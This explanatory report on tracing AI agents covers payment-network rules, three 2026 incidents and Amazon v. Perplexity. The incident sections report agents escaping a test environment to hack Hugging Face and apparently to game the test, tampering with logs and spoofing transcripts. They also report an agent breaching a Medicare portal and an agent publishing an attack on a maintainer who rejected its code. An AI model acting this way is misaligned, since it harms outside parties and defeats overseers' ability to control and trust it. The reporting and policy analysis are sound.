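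A customer's protection also depends on the type of card. Under US law, a credit-card customer can dispute a charge for something the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Regulation E, the federal rule for debit cards, deals mainly with unauthorised transfers and bank errors. It generally treats a payment as authorised if the customer gave the card to whoever made it, although the rule predates AI agents. The networks' own rules give debit customers some further protection.

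Applying these ordinary principles to the dinner gives the following likely results:

| What went wrong | Who would probably bear the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief used the customer's card through an agent | The restaurant or the issuer, depending partly on how the issuer authenticated the payment |
| The restaurant never served the dinner | The restaurant |
| The agent spent more than the recorded limit | Disputed, but a company that skipped a required check would have a weak case |
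| The agent forgot to ask for free cancellation | The customer, unless the agent's operator compensates them |

The last result is hard on the customer, who gave a clear instruction. A New York enforcement attorney on the panel argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This rule would give operators a reason to make better agents, and probably to record instructions more carefully. It would require identifying the operator, and the customer would also need a right to the operator's records.

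### How a contract reaches the restaurant

The restaurant has no contract with Visa, but it has one with its acquirer, and the acquirer has promised to follow Visa's rules. Visa could make a rule that merchants must keep an agent's signature for two years, and acquirers would add it to their contracts. A restaurant that refused could lose the ability to take cards. Visa could fine an acquirer that didn't enforce the rule, and the acquirer could pass the fine on to the restaurant. In a serious case, Visa could end the acquirer's membership.

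Visa already governs payment service firms this way (it calls them "agents", but the term has nothing to do with AI). Visa requires a bank to register any firm that handles Visa card data for the bank or its merchants, and to examine the firm's business model, finances, background and data security. The bank must also review each registered firm every year, according to Visa's registry of service providers. Visa can therefore set conditions for thousands of firms without inspecting each one itself.

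A similar duty for AI agents would be much stronger than Cloudflare's Verified status, because a website can ignore Cloudflare's label but few shops can afford to lose card payments. Contracts also apply across borders more easily than national laws do. A regulator could impose the duty on a few card networks and let them pass it on to banks and merchants around the world, though banks in other countries might object.

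The networks also have a good reason to act against fraud, because their member banks and merchants lose money to it. They have less reason to act when a purchase harms somebody else, as when an agent buys a bulk email service to send scams. The card payment still helps trace the scam, because the email company's records would lead to a cardholder.

The networks also have commercial aims. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use B2B Payments to Write the Rules for Agentic Commerce* (2026) describes them as competing to own the rules for authenticating and authorising agents. A company that earns fees from payments would then decide which agents can pay, and a small operator it rejected might have no alternative. A law that relied on the networks would need to provide an independent appeal, much as it would for a CDN.

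### Purchases that avoid registration

A registered agent that buys something nearly meets all five conditions. The restaurant knows an agent is calling, can verify its signature, can refuse agents without one, and can trace the agent through Visa. Record-keeping is the weakest part, because AP2 has no rule on how long anyone must keep a mandate.

However, an agent doesn't need to register in order to spend money:

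| | Registered agent | Agent using a stored card | Agent paying in stablecoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the service tell that an agent is calling? | Yes | Only by its behaviour | Often it knows only that software is paying |
| Can it verify an identifier? | Yes | The card, but not the agent | The wallet's key |
| Does this lead to a responsible party? | To a company and a cardholder | To a cardholder | Only if somebody knows who owns the wallet |
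| Can the service refuse callers without one? | Yes | Not without first detecting the agent | Yes, if it accepts losing the sale |
| Are there useful records? | Yes, if companies keep them | The payment record | Usually a public record of the payment, without the owner's name |

The easiest way around registration is for a customer to save a card in Chrome and let an agent fill in the restaurant's ordinary checkout. This is less serious than using an anonymous agent, because the issuer can trace the customer. But as with a borrowed calendar login, the records won't show whether the customer, an agent or a thief made the purchase.

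Agents that declare themselves may have trouble even reaching the checkout. De Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that 105 of 555 merchant sites had home pages that neither of their two declared test clients could read. The share was 29% for retail sites and 43% for the 35 travel sites. The clients gave their names without being registered shopping agents, so registration might improve access. In October 2025, Cloudflare announced plans for a rule that would let merchants admit all agents registered with Visa or Mastercard. (Whether a shop has the legal right to refuse its own customer's agent is a separate question, which Amazon has taken to court.)

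Payment systems also can't identify agents at services that charge nothing. The forty false bookings in the running example involved no payment, so neither Visa nor a bank would have a record of them. Requiring a card deposit for every booking would create a record, but it would also deter some honest guests.

A *stablecoin* is a digital currency whose value tracks an ordinary currency, usually the dollar. Agents can pay with stablecoins through a protocol called x402. A service replies to a request with its price, and the agent attaches a payment to its next request. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) found that x402 had by far the most deployed traffic of the four agent payment protocols it considered, including Visa's and Google's. Visa has responded with a card specification for the Machine Payments Protocol, another system for payments by software. Visa says the specification is meant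 to complement protocols like x402. The specification could bring some of these purchases back to cards, but sellers who prefer stablecoins don't have to use it.

### Cloudflare's agent wallets

Cloudflare announced two kinds of stablecoin wallet on 4 August 2026 (Papper, *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets*). A person or company would put money in an Account Wallet and create Virtual Wallets for its agents, each with limits on how much the agent could spend and which sellers it could pay. If a Virtual Wallet held $10 and each request cost five cents, a malfunctioning agent could make at most 200 requests. The wallet's balance limits the owner's loss, but not the harm those requests could do to others.

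Each wallet can have a name under cloudflare.pay. For example, a company's research agent might use research.example.cloudflare.pay, which is easier to recognise than a cryptographic key. A seller could then give one free trial per organisation instead of one per agent.

Using the name is optional. Roberts (2026) reports in *Cloudflare just launched a permanent ID tool and wallet for AI shopping* that users can remain pseudonymous. Papper leaves each business to decide whether to favour agents that identify themselves. Cloudflare compares unidentified agents to VPN users, who aren't necessarily untrustworthy but have to do more to prove they can be trusted.

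A seller could refuse agents that have no name, but a name alone might not lead to a person. Anyone with a Cloudflare account can reserve a name for free, and the public page for that name shows nothing else. Cloudflare would know which account the name belonged to. Roberts reports that users would fund wallets by bank transfer, which would give investigators another lead. Papper also plans to let eligible users fund wallets directly with stablecoins, which might make the owner harder to find.

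For now this is mostly a plan. On 19 August, two weeks after the announcement, Cloudflare (2026) said that customers could reserve names but could not yet send, receive or hold funds.

### What is in use

Mastercard's Agent Pay has the widest reported availability. Eco reports that Citi and US Bank customers could try it from September 2025, and that all US Mastercard holders had access by November. This access is little evidence of how many people used it. Sataua (2026) reports in *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* that many shoppers are still reluctant to let an agent spend their money.

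Visa has published its protocol, sample code and instructions for joining, and it is still adding products. PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026) reports that the head of Visa's Crypto Labs announced a new version of Visa CLI, a wallet for AI agents, on 22 November 2026. Neither network appears to have published the number or value of purchases by registered agents.

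AP2 seems to be at an earlier stage. In July 2026, Lumar, a company that tests websites, rated AP2's adoption as "early pilots" on its page *AP2*. Google had donated the protocol in April to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards.

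## Three incidents: who could trace the agent

A card payment can lead investigators to a cardholder, but most agent activity involves no purchase. In three incidents from 2026, there was no payment record to trace the agents by. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal. An agent with an unknown operator published an attack on a volunteer programmer. In each case, neither the website nor the victim identified the operator without the operator's help.

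Whether a signature would have helped depends partly on whether the agent stayed in the environment its operator intended. An agent set up to sign every request will sign the harmful ones too. But an agent that breaks out of its environment may send requests from a place where no software signs them, and may log in with somebody else's credentials.

### Hugging Face and OpenAI compare evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It ran them as agents, without some of the usual safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to do better on the test.

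| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | OpenAI's agents reach the public internet |
| 11–13 | They compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that it has detected and stopped an intrusion by an unknown party |
| 17 | OpenAI, which is a customer of Hugging Face, asks whether the intrusion affected its data |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity on its own systems |
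| 20 | The two companies find that their evidence matches |
| 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion within days. Its monitoring uses language models to separate real warnings from routine noise, and several warnings together exposed the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed it to an autonomous agent system that had carried out many thousands of actions. The company did not know which language model controlled the agent, or whether it was a commercial model or one that anybody can download. It reported the incident to law enforcement but could not name an operator.

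OpenAI's August technical report explains how the companies made the link. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its own investigation showed that the intruder had taken them. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the server name to OpenAI on its own, but the companies confirmed the link in a day by comparing what they had found.

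Until then, anyone could guess at the source. Schneier (2026) remarks in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis. Names in the evidence can also lead investigators to the wrong party. The agents had worked from an outside machine running software labelled CyberGym, the name of a security benchmark. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face said in a correction on 30 July that an unknown third party had set up and labelled the software.

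OpenAI had the best records but was slow to use them. On 27 June, a security alert led its staff to unusual agent activity in the same kind of test, and they decided not to stop the run. On 5 July, they found that an intruder had gained administrator access to an internal server, and they took the server offline. Testing resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

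### What would have traced the Hugging Face agents sooner

A signed identifier would probably not have helped. OpenAI could sign everything that leaves its network, whether or not the agents cooperated, but these agents launched the attack from the outside machine, whose requests would have carried no OpenAI signature. Hugging Face could hardly have refused all unsigned requests.

Under an account rule, investigators would have traced the activity to the wrong people, because the agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online. This would have happened however carefully the platform had checked those users' identities. OpenAI also found that its agents had used four accounts on four services during the incident. Tying each credential to a private key, as Ganesan proposes for agents, would have made the exposed credentials much less useful.

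OpenAI's own logs could have made the most difference. If its staff had investigated the agents' internet access on 8 July, they might have stopped the attack three days before it reached Hugging Face's systems. Even after the attack, they could have searched the logs for contact with Hugging Face when they read its notice on 16 July.

A laboratory's logs need checking, though. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, investigated the incident with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated, about 700 took part in the attack, and 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents also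 tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to cheat on the test.

An agent's transcript is therefore weak evidence of what the agent did unless other evidence supports the transcript. Logs that the agent can't change are better, and another organisation's logs are better still. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs it recovered from the outside machine, then compared them with its own logs. This gave it a detailed account of the attack that did not depend on OpenAI's honesty.

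### Australia learns of the breach by email

Services Australia, the government agency responsible for Medicare, needed more help from the operator. In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into an online portal for Medicare statistics. The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) calls this the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

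| Date in Australia | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox where the public can report security problems |
| 11 September | Services Australia reads the email |
| 15 September | It confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
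| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office has learned of the breach |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the breach |

Many of these dates come from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges chronologically. The dates when the agency told the Signals Directorate and contacted OpenAI come from the Guardian's reporting, as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

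OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. It found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face incident. According to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026), OpenAI then delayed telling Australia because it wanted to give a full account. In its apology on 29 September, OpenAI said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

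Some of the delay was on the Australian side. The email waited almost 36 hours because staff checked the inbox only once a day, and the agency took four more days to confirm the weakness. A company reporting a break-in by its own agent needs a better channel than an inbox for tips from the public. The proposed signature agent card wouldn't provide one, because it is meant to help websites contact an agent's operator, not to help the operator contact a website.

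The portal gave public statistics to anonymous visitors, as Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out, so there was no account to trace. Requiring an account would have created a record, but it would also have made journalists and researchers identify themselves to read public statistics.

A signature could have helped more here than at Hugging Face. The agent seems to have used its research environment's live internet access, which OpenAI has since replaced with stored copies of web pages. If OpenAI's network had signed all outgoing requests, the portal's log could have contained OpenAI's name next to every request the agent made. Other agencies could have searched for the same name, including the New South Wales crime statistics bureau and the Victorian health department, which OpenAI's agents had also breached.

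But someone at the agency would first have needed a reason to search. A request with a valid OpenAI signature might even have looked less suspicious than an unsigned one. Without better detection, the signature would mainly have helped after 10 September, when Services Australia was trying to confirm what OpenAI had told it.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted its staff for urgent review. If so, OpenAI could have warned Australia within a day or two. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have helped less. Counting from 12 August, it would have brought the email forward by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the eight weeks before that.

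A service also needs to check an operator's notice against its own records. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. OpenAI did not confirm this in its published account when the news broke, but it had told Services Australia by email that the model created "a small test file on the server". Both sides said they had no evidence that the agent accessed patients' personal records. Services Australia could check such claims only if its own logs from June still existed.

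### An agent with a name but no known operator

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts in the programming language Python. In February 2026, an AI agent using the GitHub account crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to the code. Shambaugh rejected it because, as PC Gamer reports, the task was open only to human contributors. The agent, which used the name MJ Rathbun, then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

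| Date in February | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 | The agent begins a 59-hour stretch of continuous activity |
| 11 | About eight hours in, it publishes the post |
| 13 | The stretch of activity ends |
| 17 | The operator has kept the agent running for six days since the post |
| Later | The operator contacts Shambaugh without giving a name |

The maintainers had little trouble recognising an agent. Willison (2026) notes that the proposal was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile was full of crustacean emoji, a sign of the agent software OpenClaw. The maintainers could also refuse the code without knowing whose agent had written it. But refusing it did not protect Shambaugh, because the agent published its attack on a blog that matplotlib didn't control.

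In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh attributed the piece to an "AI agent of unknown ownership". A reader, Robert Lehmann, then showed him how to analyse the account's activity. The agent had worked at regular intervals day and night, which Shambaugh took as good evidence that it was acting autonomously. In the same post, reproduced by the AI Incident Database, he accepted that the operator might still have ordered the attack.

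That caution seems right. Regular activity shows that software was running, but a person could have sent it one instruction while it ran. 404 Media points out that Moltbook, a social network for agents, contained a lot of activity by humans pretending to be agents. An outsider who sees only an account's public activity can't reliably tell an agent's actions from a person's.

The operator eventually came forward and described the agent as a social experiment in contributing to scientific software, but Shambaugh still didn't get the name of anyone he could sue. According to his account, copied on Longterm Wiki, the agent ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

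### What would have identified MJ Rathbun's operator

This agent used accounts and publishing access that its operator had given it, whether or not the operator wanted this particular post. Because it had not broken out of anything, it could have signed its requests honestly. But Shambaugh would have learned little more from a signature under the name MJ Rathbun than from the GitHub account, because neither included the operator's name.

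A GitHub rule requiring a verified person behind every automated account could have made more difference. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog, so it could have suspended both and given the operator's name to a court. If the rule had required only a working email address, an operator this careful could have supplied one that didn't identify them. But a stricter rule would burden the many programmers who run harmless automated accounts.

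The model companies' logs might also have led to a name. Splitting an agent's work between companies makes it harder for any of them to notice misbehavior, but tracing the agent requires much less information. The attack was public, so each company could have searched its logs for the text. The company whose model wrote the post would probably have found a customer account, and perhaps a payment card. Shambaugh couldn't run that search himself, and would have had to persuade several companies or a court that it was justified.

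### A laboratory with records and a lone operator

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal | matplotlib |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered the harm? | The platform | The operator | The target |
| What pointed to the operator? | Matching evidence from two companies | The operator's email | The operator's own message |
| How long did it take to identify the operator? | Nine days after the attack began | About 12 weeks | The operator stayed anonymous |
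| Did the agent stay in its intended setting? | No | It had internet access but exceeded its permission | Yes, as far as anyone knows |

A large laboratory is much easier to trace than a lone operator once somebody suspects it. OpenAI had security staff, logs of its agents' runs and the money to hire outside investigators. It was also publicly known, and the Australian government could demand explanations from its executives. Nobody needed to know which of the 1,200 agents had done what, because tracing them all to one company was enough for compensation or a penalty.

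However, the laboratory also decides what to look for and what to report. OpenAI did not consider a fourth Australian incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, serious enough to disclose under its criteria, because the activity "seemed consistent with public access". Information Age reports that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data. The institute would probably want to know about a failed attempt even if it did no damage.

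Other companies face the same choice. According to Smalley and Greig, Anthropic revealed in July that its agents had compromised at least three organisations, but did not name them. The victims may know more than the public, but outsiders can't judge whether a company has reported every case it should have.

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to deeper investigation, ideally by independent researchers. This would reduce the need to trust the operator's account, if investigators get enough access. At OpenAI, the investigators had six days on site, and the company could redact their report. In their opening statement, reprinted by beSpacific (2026), they say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

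Independent investigations would do little about lone operators, who may keep no logs and have no security staff. An operator who ran the agent out of curiosity might come forward after it embarrassed a stranger, especially if they could do so anonymously, but one who had ordered the attack or expected a claim for damages would have good reason to keep quiet. If the agent ran on a downloaded model on the operator's own computer, no model company would have a log to search. The best remaining lead would probably be GitHub's record of the account's sign-up details and network addresses, for as long as GitHub kept it.

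## Amazon v. Perplexity: whether a refusal has legal force

A website can refuse an agent it recognises, but the agent's builder may find a way around the refusal. The website's owner then has to build a better block or go to court. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a US federal appeals court considered for the first time whether an AI agent that shops on a website against the owner's wishes breaks the laws against hacking. The court held that the agent's builder probably hadn't broken them, largely because the agent worked inside the customer's own browser.

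Finding the responsible party was easy. Amazon knew that Perplexity had built the agent, and each customer was logged in to an Amazon account. But Amazon had difficulty telling whether the customer or the agent was shopping.

### A request, a block and a lawsuit

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can find a product on Amazon and buy it for the user.

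The two companies had disagreed about shopping agents before. In November 2024, according to a letter from Amazon's lawyer (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*), Perplexity was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to stop, and to keep agents out of Amazon's store until the companies reached an agreement.

In August 2025, Amazon noticed the Assistant shopping in customers' accounts while Comet identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the Assistant, and Perplexity refused. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, PPC Land reports, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that got past it. (Cloudflare separately accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler that month.)

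The fact that Comet identifies itself as Chrome is weak evidence of deception, because both browsers use the same open-source code. The quick update is better evidence that Perplexity wanted to avoid recognition. Perplexity had an obvious motive, since Amazon had said that an honest User-Agent string would let Amazon block the Assistant, according to SCC Online (2026).

Kaba's letter of 31 October gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply. Amazon sued on 4 November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In the complaint, which Insurance Journal (2025) quotes, Amazon called Perplexity's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick".

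On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a court order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data the agents had obtained, according to Jones Day (2026). Chesney reasoned that a customer's permission doesn't necessarily amount to authorisation from Amazon, as The Fashion Law's *Court Blocks Perplexity from Accessing Amazon in Agentic AI Lawsuit* explains. The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, paused it in March and set it aside on 4 August.

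On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to reconsider. In the petition, quoted by MLex (2026), it warned of "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

On 21 September, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the lower court, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that its own servers contradicted. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law instead of hacking law. No court appears to have ruled on the new complaint yet.

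### Who enters the website

To win a civil claim under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do. It also had to show that Perplexity obtained information this way and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The Ninth Circuit decided the appeal on the meaning of "access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court had interpreted "access" as entering a computer system or a particular part of one.

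The judges therefore followed the route that information takes. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, and the law firm WSGR describe it in similar terms:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon.
2. Comet runs on the user's computer. It requests a page from Amazon's server and displays it.
3. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
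4. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for the next step.
5. The Assistant carries out the instructions in Comet, which sends any new request to Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The court found the clearest account of this in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and three other organisations joined.

The court concluded that the user enters Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but neither amounts to entering. The Assistant could not violate the CFAA either, because the law punishes "whoever" gains access, which means a person or an organisation, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

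California's law defines access more broadly and can cover causing a computer to process data. But the provision Amazon relied on applies only to a person who gains or causes access, so the claim failed for the same reason.

The judges also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. The rule applies even in a civil case like this one, because the CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. If Perplexity was illegally entering Amazon's computers, a customer who asked the Assistant to buy batteries might be helping Perplexity commit a crime.

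The lack of a direct connection between Perplexity and Amazon can't explain the result by itself, though. A hacker who uses a stranger's computer to break into a bank's system doesn't connect to the bank directly either, but it would be absurd to say that the stranger broke in. Comet's users, unlike the stranger, ask for the shopping. The ruling is therefore easiest to defend when the agent does roughly what its user requested.

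The outcome is less clear if a local agent, asked only to find a cheap flight, guesses its way into a restricted part of an airline's system. The user didn't intend that, the agent isn't a person, and the builder might not have "accessed" anything. A court that applied the same reasoning strictly could find that nobody had broken the CFAA.

### Why Power Ventures did not decide the case

Amazon had a close precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). Power Ventures ran a website that brought together people's social media accounts. Facebook users had let it use their accounts, but Facebook told it to stop and tried to block it. Power Ventures continued, and the Ninth Circuit held it liable under the CFAA. Amazon had also sent a warning and blocked access, and Judge Chesney based her injunction on this precedent.

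The appeals court distinguished the two cases by what the companies' computers did. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* explains that Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. Perplexity disputed that it had gained access. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the judges in the Power Ventures case had focused on authorisation and assumed access without much analysis.

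Perplexity also had a useful precedent in *Meta v. BrandTotal*, where a district court declined to apply the CFAA to a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer. But the Assistant also clicks and buys, so neither case fitted exactly.

| Software | What contacts the website? | What does the company do? | Result under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power Ventures | The company's systems | Causes messages to go out on Facebook | Liable |
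| BrandTotal's extension | The user's browser | Collects data already on the user's computer | Not liable for the passive collection |
| Comet's Assistant | The user's browser | Receives screenshots and sends instructions | Amazon unlikely to win |
| A booking agent in the cloud | The company's rented server | Runs the browser and sends the requests | Undecided |

*Power Ventures* is still good law, which matters for the last row.

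### Agents that run in the cloud

The judges limited their holding to the Assistant's interactions with Amazon.com and wrote that they "do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They were predicting from an early record whether Amazon would win. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had suffered enough loss. They also left open whether a builder with more control over its agent might itself gain access. If Amazon could now show that Perplexity's servers do contact Amazon's, the ruling would lose its main factual basis.

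The four-person booking company rents a server, and its agent sends requests from there straight to the restaurant. Cooley expects more legal risk for agents that don't relay requests through the customer's computer. The company could still argue that its customer controls the rented browser. In *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy (2026), draws a comparison with the *Cablevision* case, in which a court attributed copies on a company's remote video recorders to the customers who had pressed the button. *Cablevision* was a copyright case, so it would help the booking company only by analogy.

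Even if the company did gain access, the restaurant would have to show that the access was unauthorised. Its booking page is open to everyone, and the Ninth Circuit held in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* that copying publicly available data is not access "without authorization". Forty false bookings might cost the restaurant $6,000, but the empty tables probably wouldn't count towards the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, because the Act is mainly concerned with technological harm, such as the cost of investigating an intrusion.

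A store with password-protected accounts would have a stronger case, but the court would then have to decide whose permission counts. Under *Power Ventures*, the customer's permission is not enough once the store has clearly withdrawn its own. *AI Agents and the CFAA* (Kerr, 2026) supports a different test for shared passwords, under which someone who uses another person's login is authorised only while acting as that person's agent. An assistant that used the login to buy the requested batteries would pass this test, but a company that used it to collect prices for its own business would not.

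The ruling gives builders a reason to move agents from the cloud to the user's computer, where websites may have weaker legal claims against them. The move would also make enforcement harder, because local agents were the hardest to recognise in the detection experiments and so are the hardest to block.

### Amazon's case for refusing the Assistant

An agent with access to someone's shopping account can do damage if an attacker takes control of it. Kaba's letter cites security researchers who found that one click could make Comet steal data. Others found that Comet would open a link in an obviously fraudulent email and ask the user for bank login details. The letter also argues that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. If Amazon knew when the Assistant was shopping, it could ask the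 customer to confirm unusual orders.

The Ninth Circuit was not convinced that these security concerns justified an injunction. The risk is realistic, but Amazon could address much of it by identifying the Assistant without blocking it.

Amazon also wants to decide how its store works. In its letter, Amazon complains that the Assistant might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it doesn't offer to add an item to a delivery already on its way. The court found this evidence of harm weak and abstract. Customers who dislike the Assistant's choices can stop using it.

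Amazon makes the argument more persuasively when it compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. A restaurant may have good reason to refuse a delivery app, since diners will blame the restaurant when the food arrives cold. Similarly, Amazon could have to handle returns and complaints when an agent gets a purchase wrong.

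### The case for the user's own assistant

Perplexity argues that shopping with an assistant is the customer's choice. In a statement reported by Customer Experience Dive, it accused Amazon of rejecting people's "right to hire labor". Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reports that Perplexity also says Comet stores login details only on the user's device. This partly answers the security argument, but the Assistant still sends Perplexity screenshots of whatever the user's account displays.

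Amazon's motives may also be commercial. It earns money from advertisements that an agent can ignore, and it has its own shopping chatbot, Rufus. PPC Land reports that Amazon was testing Buy For Me, which buys products from other companies' websites, and that in August 2025 Amazon restricted bots from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. Because Amazon has its own AI shopping tools, it is a poor judge of whether rival tools are good for customers. The appeals court gave weight to this side of the argument, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

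Perplexity's supporters worried mainly about how the CFAA could be used against other developers and researchers. EFF says large companies often use the law to bully developers of helpful tools, and that developers who come to it for legal advice frequently ask about the risk. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a separate brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, called the ruling a win for independent journalism and research. For example, a researcher might use an automated browser to check whether a store shows different prices to different people. Under Amazon's reading of the CFAA, one letter from the store could expose the browser's maker to criminal liability.

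These are good reasons not to treat an unwelcome agent as a hacker, but they don't explain why the agent should pass for a person. A legislature could separate the two questions by requiring shopping agents to identify themselves and forbidding large stores to refuse agents merely because they compete with the store's own tools. Amazon would get the information it needs for security, and Perplexity would no longer lose access by identifying its agent. Researchers who investigate a store would need an exception to the identification requirement.

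### Blocking an agent and suing its builder

Amazon failed to get an order under the hacking laws to stop Perplexity from getting around its August 2025 block on the Assistant. The ruling does not require Amazon to let the Assistant in, and Amazon did not need a court's permission to block it.

Amazon has kept using the right to block. On 20 September 2026, it began turning away Meta's Muse. Constantin reports that users saw a message saying an unauthorised agent was violating Amazon's Conditions of Use. Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself. About three weeks later, some of Muse's requests were carrying signatures. Access to a store that size is a strong incentive to sign requests, though the timing doesn't prove that the block was the reason.

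A block without legal backing can be expensive to maintain. If Amazon needs five days to develop a new way of recognising an agent, and the agent's builder needs one day to evade it, the agent is blocked for only one day in six. Amazon can afford to keep developing new methods, but a restaurant probably can't.

Terms of service give a website another way to enforce a refusal. The Ninth Circuit wrote in a footnote that its ruling does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access through terms for its users. Breaking those terms isn't hacking, but it can be a breach of contract. LinkedIn lost its CFAA argument against hiQ in the appeals court, but the district court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended when both sides accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

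Amazon's customers have agreed to its conditions, so it could suspend their accounts or sue them. But that would punish people who came to buy something, and Goldman warns that stricter terms could accidentally expose ordinary users to legal risk. To sue Perplexity for breach, Amazon needs a contract with Perplexity. Perplexity's 2024 Amazon accounts and its promise to stop using agents might provide one. Terms protect the restaurant less because its visitors can book without an account, and courts are more willing to enforce terms that a visitor has clicked to accept than terms behind a link at the bottom of a page.

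Other claims could reach the builder without a contract. WSGR mentions several that the ruling left open:

| Claim | What the website would generally have to show | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tortious interference | The builder knowingly led users to break their contract with the website | The users' terms must be enforceable |
| Trespass to chattels | The agent harmed the website's computers or interfered with their use | One customer's agent hardly slows a large store's servers |
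| Circumvention under copyright law | The builder got past a measure that controls access to copyrighted work | Much of what a shopping agent needs, such as a price, isn't copyrightable |

An interference claim seems to fit Amazon's situation best. Amazon had told Perplexity about its conditions several times, and Perplexity kept offering customers a tool that broke them. Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a software company whose customers appear to have run its software to buy scarce tickets. That suggests a software maker can be liable even if its customers run the software.

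All of these claims need a defendant. Perplexity is a known company with money and a reputation to protect, so even the threat of a lawsuit might change its behaviour. If an anonymous operator's agent gets around the restaurant's block, the restaurant has to find the operator before it can bring any of these claims.

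## Legal duties to authenticate callers: telephone calls and AI agents

Amazon could sue Perplexity because Amazon knew which company had built the Assistant. To enforce rules against unknown operators, a legislature could require agents to identify themselves, or require services to refuse agents that don't. The United States already has similar rules for telephone calls. Telephone companies must sign the calls they put onto the network, and must refuse calls from companies missing from a federal database.

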